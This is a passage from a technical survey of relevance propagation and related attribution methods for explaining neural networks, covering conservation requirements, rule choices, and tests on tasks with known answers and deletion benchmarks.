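*Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends Integrated Gradients to other representations and shows that, for the Fourier transform, this is equivalent to adding a virtual layer to ordinary Integrated Gradients. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes alternatives that hide parts of the spectrum and record the model's output. The version that uses random masks works with any model, but it needs many samples and often gives noisy results.

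### Explaining the distance between two datasets

A further extension moves from single points to whole datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into another, using the cheapest possible matching. For points $x_k$ in the first dataset and $y_l$ in the second,

$$z_{kl} = \lVert x_k - y_l \rVert_q, \qquad \mathcal{W}_p = \Big( \sum_{k,l} \gamma^\star_{kl} \, z_{kl}^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

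Here $\gamma^\star_{kl}$ is the share of the data that the best matching moves from $x_k$ to $y_l$. The exponent $q$ sets how differences in individual features combine into a distance ($q = 2$ gives Euclidean distance), and a larger $p$ gives more weight to long moves.

Finding the best matching takes an iterative optimisation, which has no simple layered form. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) therefore finds the matching first and then holds it fixed, so that the two formulas above become the two layers of a network. Small changes to the data usually leave the best matching unchanged, so fixing it causes little error for them, but removing a whole feature can change the matching.

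Relevance passes first to pairs of points and then to features:

$$R_{kl} = \frac{\gamma^\star_{kl} \, z_{kl}^\alpha}{\sum_{k',l'} \gamma^\star_{k'l'} \, z_{k'l'}^\alpha} \, \mathcal{W}_p, \qquad R_i = \sum_{k,l} \frac{|x_{ki} - y_{li}|^\beta}{\sum_{i'} |x_{ki'} - y_{li'}|^\beta} \, R_{kl}$$

Both steps conserve the total. With $\alpha = p$ and $\beta = q$, the rules give the same result as Gradient × Input with the matching held constant. Naumann and colleagues use $\alpha = p$ but cap $\beta$ at $p + 2$, because a very large $\beta$ would give nearly all of a pair's relevance to one feature.

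Suppose the first dataset contains (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the second contains (3, 1) and (12, 6). Matching the points in that order is optimal and gives squared distances of 10 and 40. With $p = q = 2$, the Wasserstein distance is $\sqrt{(10 + 40)/2} = 5$. The first pair has a relevance of 1, with 0.9 from the first feature and 0.1 from the second. The second pair has a relevance of 4, with 0.4 from the first feature and 3.6 from the second. The total relevance is therefore 1.3 for the first feature and 3.7 for the second. The first pair's share of the relevance would be a third with $p = 1$ and about a thousandth with $p = 10$, although the matching would be the same.

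Naumann and colleagues tested the method by keeping or removing the most relevant features and recomputing the distance. They used six tabular datasets and five settings of $p$ and $q$. Their method matched or beat all three baselines to two decimal places in 29 of the 30 cases, and in the other it scored 12.84 against 12.85. The lead was small in the most common settings. With $p = 1$ and ordinary distances, the method is equivalent to a baseline that averages over matched pairs. With $p = q = 2$, it led the best baseline by 0.05 on one dataset and by at most 0.01 on the others.

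The differences were larger in more extreme settings. On robot failure data with $q = \infty$, where only the largest feature difference counts, the method scored 1.14 and the best baseline 0.92. The closest competitor overall removed one feature at a time and solved the matching problem again each time, which took about 10 to 94 times as long.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the explanation recovers real changes. They took measurements of air quality, household electricity and appliance use at one hour of the day and again up to six hours later. The two samples came from different days, so the method was never given the true pairs. They then used cosine similarity to compare the method's feature scores with the average squared change of each feature within the same day.

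| Data | Best matching | Every point matched equally with all others | Same score for every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.85–0.95 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Electricity | 0.83–0.88 | 0.88–0.98 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Appliances | 0.51–0.81 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.38–0.65 |

On the electricity data, the optimal matching, which turns one sample into the other with the least overall movement, did worse at every time lag than giving all features the same score. Evidently, households' consumption didn't change that way. Matching every point equally with all points in the other sample worked better there, but finding that out requires knowing the true pairs. On images of the same tissue with different stains, the optimal matching scored at least 0.99. Naumann and colleagues accordingly say the method explains the Wasserstein model, including its bias toward short moves, and not the underlying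 process.

The scores can also help a classifier work on images from a new source. In a benchmark with four image sources, removing the features that contributed most to the distance between two sources improved accuracy on the second. On unscaled data, the researchers first had to divide each relevance by a power of the feature's standard deviation, because relevance alone missed some source-specific features.

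A variant divides the distance among directions in feature space instead of single features. Like a virtual layer, it rotates the data without changing the ordinary distances between points. The researchers applied it to two collections of face photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. One direction accounted for about 26% of the distance and reflected the smaller number of young women in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Directions that contributed less corresponded to glasses, tennis equipment and photographs with more than one person.

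## What an output must satisfy before relevance can be conserved

The derivations for recurrent cells, graphs, similarity scores, clusters and anomalies use different formulas but require similar properties of the output. An output of zero must be meaningful, because relevance scores divide up the output's distance from zero. The output must also scale with the input in a way that suits the units of the explanation (single features, pairs or walks). When an output lacks these properties, researchers usually rewrite the model or hold part of it constant, and either choice can change the explanation.

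### A meaningful zero

A two-class model that is completely uncertain gives each class a probability of 0.5. An explanation that conserves this probability would have to distribute 0.5 among features that favour neither class. The log-odds, which Kauffmann and colleagues use as the evidence for cluster membership, are zero at this point, so the relevance to distribute totals zero.

A density is closest to zero for the most extreme anomalies, so they would have the least relevance to distribute. Taking the negative logarithm corrects this. Kauffmann and colleagues note that the raw score of a one-class SVM only ranks points and doesn't give an absolute level of anomaly. A detector can therefore rank points well and still have a score unsuitable for explanation.

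Even a classifier's raw scores have a partly arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 10 to the relevance of each class. The difference between two class scores is unaffected by this shift. Schnake and colleagues explained such a difference for their sentiment network. For molecules, they centred the predicted energy before explaining it, so that zero represented a typical molecule.

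Similarity scores can have the same weakness. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A photograph of a koala had a similarity of 0.33 with the correct caption and 0.20 with "a photo of a car". About 60% of the correct caption's score is therefore similarity that an unrelated caption also has, and an explanation that conserves relevance has to distribute that part too.

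### Scaling and Euler's theorem

Suppose that scaling the input by $t > 0$ scales the output by $t^k$, so that $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k \, f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores, so these scores add up to the output only if $k = 1$.

| Output | What is scaled | Degree $k$ |
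|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without biases | Input features | 1 |
| Dot product of two such networks | Features of both inputs | 2 |
| Squared distance | Differences from the reference | 2 |
| Graph network with $T$ layers, no biases | Edges | $T$ |
| Cosine similarity | Either vector | 0 |

Dividing the scores by $k$ restores the total whenever $k$ isn't zero, but the scores may still not show how features interact. A squared distance is a sum of terms that each involve one feature, so half of Gradient × Input gives exactly those terms. Each term of a dot product or a graph network depends jointly on several features or edges, so BiLRP scores pairs of features and GNN-LRP scores walks through the graph.

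The theorem also shows why a distance has to be measured from its reference. The point (3, 1) has a squared distance of 10 from (0, 0), and Gradient × Input gives 18 and 2, which sum to twice the output. Adding 10 to both features of both points leaves the distance unchanged, but Gradient × Input on the raw features then gives 78 and 22, which sum to ten times the output.

The GNN-LRP derivation applies only to outputs that are piecewise linear as well as of the right degree. A molecule's dipole moment, the length of a vector $\mu$, has degree 1 but is a curved function of $\mu$. Schnake and colleagues therefore replaced the length with the dot product of $\mu$ and its own predicted direction, which they held fixed. If $\mu$ is (3, 4), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the dot product is 5, the same as the length. The new output is linear in $\mu$, so GNN-LRP can proceed as it does for energy.

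### Why cosine similarity cancels to zero

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so multiplying one of them by a positive number doesn't change it. By Euler's theorem, the Gradient × Input scores for that vector must then sum to zero. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the fixed vector (1, 0), but its scores are 0.384 and −0.384.

| Method | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
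|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input with the norm held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Nishankar and colleagues use the remedy in the second row. They hold the product of the two vectors' lengths constant, which leaves a dot product. For CLIP they also hold the caption fixed, so the score has degree 1 in the image's embedding and all the relevance goes to the image.

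The same cancellation can happen inside a network. Layer normalisation, for example, gives the same output when its input vector is scaled. If a program does not apply the special rule to one such layer, the relevance passed back through it sums to zero without raising an error. Nishankar and colleagues added a check that stops the program in this case.

AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, failed to conserve relevance in five image models that contain operations it has no rules for. The relevance at the input summed to zero in four models and to 3.08 times the class score in the fifth. The highest-scoring pixel still lay on the correct object in 80% to 98% of 100 images, so a heatmap can look right even when relevance is not conserved.

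HiLRP did better, but its pixel scores summed to only 0.13 to 0.77 times the class score. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to the gamma rule in the layers that first process the pixels. They claim exact conservation only for tokens inside the network, through the operations their proof covers.

### What disappears when a part is held constant

In the cosine example, the second feature receives no relevance when the norm is treated as constant, even though removing that feature would raise the cosine from 0.6 to 1. The feature affects the cosine only through the norm, so the explanation omits its influence. Similarly, the signal-take-all rule omits the influence of whatever sets a gate, and explanations of a Wasserstein distance omit the influence of the choice of matching.

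Suppose one group of walks contributes (3, 0) to the dipole moment vector and another contributes (0, 4). With the vector's direction held fixed, the groups receive relevances of 1.8 and 3.2. Removing the first group would shorten the vector from 5 to 4, a loss of 1 rather than 1.8, because the direction would also change.

Ignoring an influence can still be better than assigning relevance to it badly. The attention weights in a transformer come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If all the scores are zero, the weights are equal rather than zero, so the softmax has no natural baseline for relevance. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax using a Taylor approximation. In a comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, this rule kept 29% of the relevance, while holding the weights constant, which ignores the scores' influence, kept 82%. However,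 AttnLRP's rule localised objects better on one standard vision transformer.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares relevance scores from two rules, AttnLRP and one that treats attention weights as constant, with the effect of removing each word from a film review. On short texts, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was about 0.25 for both.

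Holding a term constant doesn't always help, either. MobileViT-v2, one of the models Nishankar and colleagues studied, subtracts an average taken over the whole image, so every location depends on every other. When they held that average constant, the heatmaps became less accurate and conservation didn't improve, and they left the model out of their conservation results.

### Two ways of writing the same function

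Relevance propagation follows the steps of a computation, so two programs with identical outputs can have different explanations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* illustrates this with $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$, where the inputs 2, 3 and 4 give an output of 24. Under the half rule, each factor's share depends on which multiplication comes first.

| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
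|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function has degree 3, so Gradient × Input gives every factor 24, and dividing by 3 would give each 8 in either order of multiplication. The half rule instead corrects for one multiplication at a time, so a factor that takes part in two multiplications is halved twice.

The accompanying 2025 experiment compared two small attention networks without a softmax, both trained to recognise handwritten digits. Attention multiplies three matrices, the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. One network computed $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$. They had the same weights, computed the same function and were 85% accurate. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients were identical.

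Identical heatmaps can still be poor. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing single pixels, and AttnLRP's correlation was close to zero for both networks. The experiment doesn't apply directly to ordinary transformers, because the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order.

The problem can also arise without products. For example, $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_2)$ equals $x_1$ whenever both inputs are positive. At (1, 1), the plain rule gives the features 1 and 0, just as it would if the formula were simply $x_1$. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ gives them 2/3 and 1/3, although small changes to $x_2$ don't affect the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as a general limitation of LRP, which conserves relevance by construction but, under some rules, gives relevance to an input that has no effect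 on the function's output.

Researchers have agreed on a standard form for some layers. After training, batch normalisation rescales a convolution's output by fixed numbers, so one can merge the two layers before explaining the network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* suggests treating whole attention blocks in a similar way, but doesn't test the idea.

### Whether the problem can justify the structure

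One defence of relevance propagation is that the problem itself singles out a natural structure. Kauffmann and colleagues argue this for anomaly detection, where they prefer a minimum over distances to a sum of similarities.

This defence holds up well for their model. One can compute the same anomaly score as the negative logarithm of summed similarities or as a soft minimum over squared distances. Dividing relevance in proportion to the similarities gives each known example the same share as the soft minimum does. The two versions differ when relevance passes from examples to features. A squared distance is zero when the point coincides with the example, and it splits into one term per feature. A Gaussian similarity is 1 at that point and never reaches zero, so it has no root point to expand from. The preference for distances therefore rests on a checkable requirement. So does the choice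 between the two networks for kernel k-means, only one of which starts with a linear layer.

The defence is weaker for attention without a softmax. The order $(QK^\top)V$ matches the usual description, in which the model compares queries with keys and uses the results to weight the values. Programmers choose $Q(K^\top V)$ because it is faster on long sequences. One could run the fast version and explain the slow one, since their outputs are identical, but the explanation would have to include that choice. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ there is no reason to prefer either order of multiplication.

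### A rule for every operation

*Always Keep Your Promises* proposes DynamicLRP, which works with elementary operations and so needs no new rule for each type of layer. Deep learning libraries already record these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP passes relevance back through the same graph.

The recorded graph doesn't contain everything relevance propagation needs. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the library doesn't need to store $a$ and $b$, but relevance can't be divided between them without their values. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds an operation that stored enough to recompute the missing value. It then completes the postponed steps.

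DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models, including language, speech and image models and a version of Mamba. It needed no model-specific code. Coverage means only that a rule exists for a node, and the tests of explanation quality used just four models, none of them Mamba. In tests that removed parts of the image, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP on a vision transformer and scored 1.77 on VGG-16, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library.

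For the vision transformer, the researchers copied AttnLRP's settings and skipped the softmax, so someone still had to choose suitable rules for the model. Conservation also still holds one operation at a time, so the explanation still depends on the order in which the program multiplies.

### Classical rules as an entropic projection

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, derive the classical rules without a Taylor expansion. They treat relevance as a flow through the network's connections, with conservation at every hidden neuron as a constraint. Many flows satisfy this constraint, so they add a reference $\rho_{jk}$ for each connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, taken from the forward pass. They then look for the flow whose division at each neuron is closest to that of the reference, as measured by relative entropy,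 a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the references into each neuron don't sum to zero, the solution is unique:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{\rho_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} \rho_{j'k}} \, R_k$$

Setting $\rho_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ gives the plain rule. Keeping only the positive contributions gives the limit of the gamma rule for large $\gamma$, provided the activations aren't negative.

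This derivation no longer requires a root point or a network made of successive layers, so connections may skip layers. The output may even be discontinuous, as it can be in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only some of its subnetworks.

The choice of reference remains open. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful explanation. The minimum relative entropy is always zero, because some conserving flow divides relevance exactly as the reference does, so the optimisation returns the reference's division. For a gated product, a reference made of the two factors' values would give the proportional rule, which has little other support.

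They also propose a new rule, Sinkhorn propagation, which compares the flow with the reference over the whole network instead of neuron by neuron. It also conserves relevance, but it can assign different relevance in two networks that compute the same function. In their example, two hidden neurons contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. A classical rule sends them 4 and 1, while the Sinkhorn rule sends 3.33 and 1.67. Making the first neuron's activation nine times larger and its outgoing weight nine times smaller leaves the function unchanged. The classical shares stay the same, but the first neuron's Sinkhorn share rises to 4.29.

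### Conservation leaves many explanations

Gibaru and Nyiri compared these rules on VGG-16, counting the biases as inputs. All of them conserved the class score up to rounding error.

| Rule | Share taken by biases | Negative share of pixel relevance | Blurring test | Correlation between two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| Positive contributions only | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
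| Positive contributions get 2, negative get −1 | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 1.00 |

The blurring test measures how much more the class score falls from blurring the most relevant patches first than from blurring the least relevant first. A random order scored about zero, and the plain rule scored barely higher. The plain rule assigned only 8% of the class score to the pixels, and its positive and negative relevance scores largely cancelled out within each patch.

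The last column compares each rule's pixel rankings for the most likely class and the runner-up. Only the plain rule's ranking changed noticeably with the class. The other three rules did much better in the blurring test, but they highlighted practically the same pixels for both classes, so their heatmaps can't explain why the network scored one class above the other.

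## Tests on tasks where the correct explanation is known

Many different explanations conserve relevance, so researchers also compare explanations with a known answer. This is hard on real data, because an odd heatmap can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model made its decision for odd reasons and the explanation correctly shows them. Human judgement doesn't determine which is the case. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give an example from a collection of newsgroup posts. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns to associate the name with that topic. LRP marked the name as relevant, but a human annotator had not.

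An artificial task removes most of the ambiguity about whether the network or the explanation is wrong. Researchers choose the rule that links input to output, then train a network until it makes almost no errors. If an explanation still highlights the wrong inputs, the explanation is probably at fault, provided the network solves the task the way the researchers intended.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

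Arras and colleagues built a task of this kind for LSTMs. The input is a sequence of random numbers, each in one of two channels. Exactly two numbers are in the second channel, and the network has to output their sum or, in another version, the earlier number minus the later one. A correct explanation gives these two numbers relevance in proportion to their values, with the sign reversed for the subtracted number, and gives the other numbers none.

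Each network had one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. For each version, the researchers trained 50 networks on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers and tested each on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 numbers. The mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. The table gives the correlation between each number and its relevance, averaged over the 50 networks, and the share of relevance that the two numbers received in the subtraction task. All values are percentages.

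| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Subtraction, share of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × Input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
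| Half rule | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute-value rule | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional rule | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's internal state into a part due to one chosen input and a part due to the rest. The proportional and absolute-value rules give the two numbers about 15% of the relevance, the same as if it were spread evenly over the whole sequence.

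Only signal-take-all and Gradient × Input pass the subtraction test. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the two numbers, so the network uses its gates to track which came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because it replaces one number with zero, and the network was never trained on sequences with only one relevant number. They suggest that contextual decomposition fails because it replaces the activation functions with linear approximations, which are inaccurate when the gates saturate.

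Gradient × Input was almost certain to pass this test, because it depends only on the function the network computes, and for a linear function its scores are exactly correct. The test is harder for the LRP rules, which have to propagate relevance through the cell.

Signal-take-all does worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspect that larger networks also store the numbers' values in their gates, which receive no relevance under this rule. They note that the same can happen in the addition task if all the numbers are positive. In the versions they chose, the numbers had to pass through the cell input, the path that signal-take-all follows.

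### An event that acts through a gate

Another task in the same chapter gave the opposite result. An agent moves left or right along a line, where it can pick up a moneybag and collect coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the moneybag, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end. An LSTM took four yes-or-no features per step as input (bag collected, coin collected, moved left, moved right) and predicted the final reward. It used one of the redesigned cells, with an input gate but no forget or output gate.

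The trained network stored the moneybag event and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. The proportional and half rules also gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic results because it comes from individual episodes rather than a score over thousands of sequences. When relevance passed through the gates, a small amount stayed trapped in the cell.

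The two tasks give different results because their networks use gates for different purposes. The arithmetic task is based on an older one in which markers indicated which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. The moneybag is such a marker, since it is worth nothing by itself but determines whether the coins count. The arithmetic test therefore leaves out the kind of input that signal-take-all misses.

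The cells also differ. In the redesigned cell, the signal is always positive, so the root-point argument for signal-take-all doesn't apply and the proportional rule is numerically stable. A standard LSTM trained on real data may use some gates to filter its memory and others to respond to decisive events. Neither test can show which rule suits such an LSTM unless it is also known what its gates do.

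### Mixed documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues, who had not developed LRP, tested it on networks trained on real text. They devised two tests in which the approximate location of the evidence is known.

In the *hybrid-document test*, a network classifies documents made by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining them ten at a time. If the network predicts "electronics", the word with the highest relevance should be in a sentence from an electronics post. The test sets were newsgroup posts on 20 topics and positive or negative reviews of restaurants and businesses.

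The *agreement test* uses Wikipedia sentences that are unaltered except that they stop just before the verb. The network predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural, and the most relevant word should be the subject. In "the link provided by the editor above", the subject is "link", although "editor" is closer to the missing verb.

The table shows how often the most relevant word was in the right place when the network was an LSTM.

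| Method | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 91% | 79% | 86% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| Gradient × Input | 81% | 59% | 73% |
| Occlusion of single words | 74% | 60% | 86% |
| Random word | 70% | 22% | 27% |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 66% |

Poerner and colleagues introduced LIMSSE, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for random snippets of up to six words. It was the best method in most of the hybrid-document tests. In the agreement test it did no better than picking the last word, because a short snippet often can't contain both the subject and the end of the sentence.

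LRP and DeepLIFT, a similar backward pass that explains the difference from a reference input, were the most consistent methods across all the networks and tests. With a convolutional network, LRP and Gradient × Input both scored 89% on newsgroup posts, as expected, since the two are equivalent in ReLU networks. The researchers always used signal-take-all for the gates in recurrent networks, so the results don't show how other product rules would have performed.

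They also examined about 20,000 sentences for which each network predicted the wrong form of the verb. A faithful explanation should highlight a noun that agrees with the wrong verb form, not the true subject. LRP's top word was such a noun in 52% to 63% of cases, depending on the network, compared with about 12% for a random word. This is good evidence that LRP reflects how the model made its prediction and doesn't simply pick out grammatical subjects.

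The answers in these tests are only approximately right. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a sensible clue to the plural. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the percentages. The tests also check only the top word, so the rest of the heatmap could be wrong without affecting the score.

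### Matching digits

For similarity models, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the output of a hand-written program that compares two sequences of six digits and counts the matches. The network's mean squared error was about 0.001. It received each digit as a vector of ten numbers, and the vectors of different digits were correlated so that the task would not be too easy. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding of 50 dimensions.

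The correct explanation is a grid of six by six digit pairs in which only the matching pairs have a score. The researchers summed each method's scores to a grid of this size and measured its cosine similarity to the correct one. They compared BiLRP with three baselines:

- *Saliency* multiplies the two input values and squares the result. It ignores the model entirely, so it couldn't tell matching pairs from the others.
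- *Curvature* squares the second derivative of the similarity. It did no better than saliency.
- *Hessian × Product* recovered the matches fairly well but added spurious negative scores.

BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ removed most of the spurious scores and came closest to the correct grid. The best $\gamma$ was small but not zero, which supports the gamma rule over the plain rule. However, the researchers needed the correct grid to find this value, and nobody knows the correct explanation for a real similarity model.

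The benchmark assumes that two networks that compute the same function must have the same explanation, which LRP doesn't guarantee. A low score could therefore mean that the network counts matches in an unusual way. BiLRP's high score is easier to interpret, because an explanation is unlikely to reproduce the correct grid by accident.

### Patterns planted in graphs

For graphs, researchers usually plant a pattern that determines the label and check whether the explanation highlights it. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted four kinds of signal in graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, modelled on the ways genes interact. A "needle" is a single decisive node, a "hub" is a central node with its neighbours, a "pathway" is a connected group of five nodes, and a "cascade" is a chain of five nodes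 along which the signal grows. They trained a three-layer graph network on 300 graphs of each kind.

The network classified every test graph correctly. The next table gives the share of absolute attribution that fell on the signal nodes. LRP used the epsilon rule and scored individual nodes rather than walks. Saliency here means the gradient of the output.

| Signal | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | GNNExplainer |
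|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

On pathways and cascades, saliency and GNNExplainer did only slightly better than an even spread, which would give five of twelve nodes a combined share of 0.42. The methods came in a different order on the needle task, where saliency ranked the decisive node first in every graph, GNNExplainer in 90% of them, and LRP and Integrated Gradients in 70%.

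A second experiment compared LRP rules. For hubs, pathways and cascades, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked a signal node first. A rule that keeps only positive contributions, and another that weights positive and negative contributions separately, did so in only 60% to 64% of cases. All four rules did poorly on the needle task, ranking the decisive node first in 27% to 33% of graphs. But this time the network was only about 80% accurate on that task, so the low scores may partly reflect the model's errors, which artificial tasks are supposed to keep separate from errors in the explanation.

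Higgins and colleagues then applied the methods to real data. They trained a graph network on gene activity in 1,222 breast cancer samples, connecting genes according to known protein interactions. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. They looked at the attribution around TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, four well-known cancer genes with many connections.

With Integrated Gradients, attribution was zero at the hubs, highest among their direct neighbours and lower farther away. LRP gave a flatter version of this pattern, and around BRCA1 its scores were higher two steps away than one. The researchers conclude that the relevant signal is spread over a hub's neighbourhood. A simpler possible explanation is that the hubs' input values were zero, since both methods normally give such nodes no attribution, however sensitive the model is to them. Saliency, which doesn't multiply by the input,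 gave high scores to ESR1 and TP53 themselves.

Integrated Gradients concentrated attribution 4.4 to 11.2 times as much around the four hubs as in the background, but LRP did so only 1.6 to 2.9 times as much. The researchers also measured how well each method ranked the genes around a hub above all others, where 0.5 is chance. LRP scored about 0.4, Integrated Gradients 0.3 and saliency 0.6. When they combined the methods' rankings and tuned the weights, LRP received a weight of zero. These results don't show that LRP was wrong about the network, because a classifier may rely on genes other than the well-known ones.

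### Outside tests of graph explanations

LRP did worse in a test by another independent group. Borile, Perotti and Panisson (2023), in *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that predict whether two nodes should be connected. In one of their artificial graphs, a link belongs wherever it would complete a triangle, so the triangle's other two edges are the correct explanation. In the example they show, Integrated Gradients highlighted these edges, but LRP with the epsilon rule did not. On an untrained, hand-built model with five nodes, however, LRP's scores resembled those of Integrated Gradients, which matched the known answer.

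Borile and colleagues also found that explanations were much worse when the network compared nodes by cosine similarity instead of a dot product. They attribute this to the normalisation, which pushes the scores towards zero, as in the cancellation that follows from Euler's theorem.

Independent tests of GNN-LRP's walk scores are harder to find. The method's own developers ran the infection simulation in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, where the top five walks usually included the true chain. *GInX-Eval* (2023) compared a dozen methods on graphs that mostly had known answers, but it did not include LRP. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) considered GNN-LRP for *Measuring What Matters* but left it out because it didn't meet their criteria, which included an explicit open-source licence and separate scores for edges and node features.

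Nerini and colleagues also object to planted answers in general, because a network may have learned something other than the pattern its designers intended. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) lists generating artificial data as a common pitfall. If the planted pattern is a house-shaped group of five nodes, for example, a network may need only the roof to recognise it. An explanation that highlights just the roof would then be faithful but score badly. To address the shortage of reliable answers, *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a generator that produces many kinds of graph together with their explanations. This variety makes tests broader, but it doesn't ensure that a network uses the planted pattern.

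### From small tasks to large models

Arras and colleagues call the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient. They argue that a method that fails on an LSTM with one memory cell is unlikely to be reliable on a larger one. The results of Poerner and colleagues only partly support this. Occlusion fails at subtraction, but on their LSTM it found the subject of the verb as often as LRP did, 86% of the time. It failed at subtraction because it created an input unlike any in the small network's training data, and a network trained on varied sentences is probably less affected by a missing word.

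A method that does well on one of these tests may not do well on other tasks or larger models. Gradient × Input is almost perfect on the arithmetic task but was 20 percentage points behind LRP on the newsgroup posts. A one-cell network that computes a linear function doesn't have the noisy gradients that make Gradient × Input unreliable in larger models. Signal-take-all gets worse as soon as the LSTM has more cells, even on the same task.

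The correct explanation is also less certain for larger networks. A network with 17 parameters has few ways to subtract two numbers, so we can be fairly confident about which inputs matter and how. A network with thousands of neurons can often solve the same task in several ways, including by using its gates or only part of a planted pattern, so a mismatch with the intended answer is weaker evidence against the explanation.

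## Tests that delete words, nodes or pixels

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a large network trained on real data, so a deletion test checks an explanation by changing the input and running the network again. It removes features from most to least relevant and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation has identified the features that support it. Deleting features in random order gives a baseline. Many tests also delete the least relevant features first, in which case the output should stay high or rise.

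The test depends only on how the relevance scores rank the features, so it can't detect scores of the wrong size. The tester must also choose what to leave in place of a deleted feature, and that choice differs between sentences, graphs and images.

### Removing words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues tested their product rules on an LSTM that rates sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It classified 46.3% of sentences correctly. They kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, computed each word's relevance for the true class, and removed up to five words from each sentence. They removed the most relevant words first from sentences the network had classified correctly, expecting accuracy to fall, and the least relevant words first from sentences it had misclassified, expecting accuracy to rise.

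On the correctly classified sentences, signal-take-all, occlusion and contextual decomposition did about equally well, followed by Gradient × Input and then the squared gradient. The proportional, absolute-value and half rules were hardly better than a random order. On the misclassified sentences, the best method was a version of occlusion that measures the change in the predicted probability, and those three rules were again close to random. The squared gradient did worse than random on these sentences because its low values indicate words that hardly matter, such as "the", rather than words that count against the class.

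The product rules perform about as they did in the arithmetic tests, but occlusion and contextual decomposition do far better here than they did on subtraction. Occlusion has an advantage in deletion tests because it scores a word by setting its vector to zero and measuring the change in the output, which is almost the same as the first step of the test.

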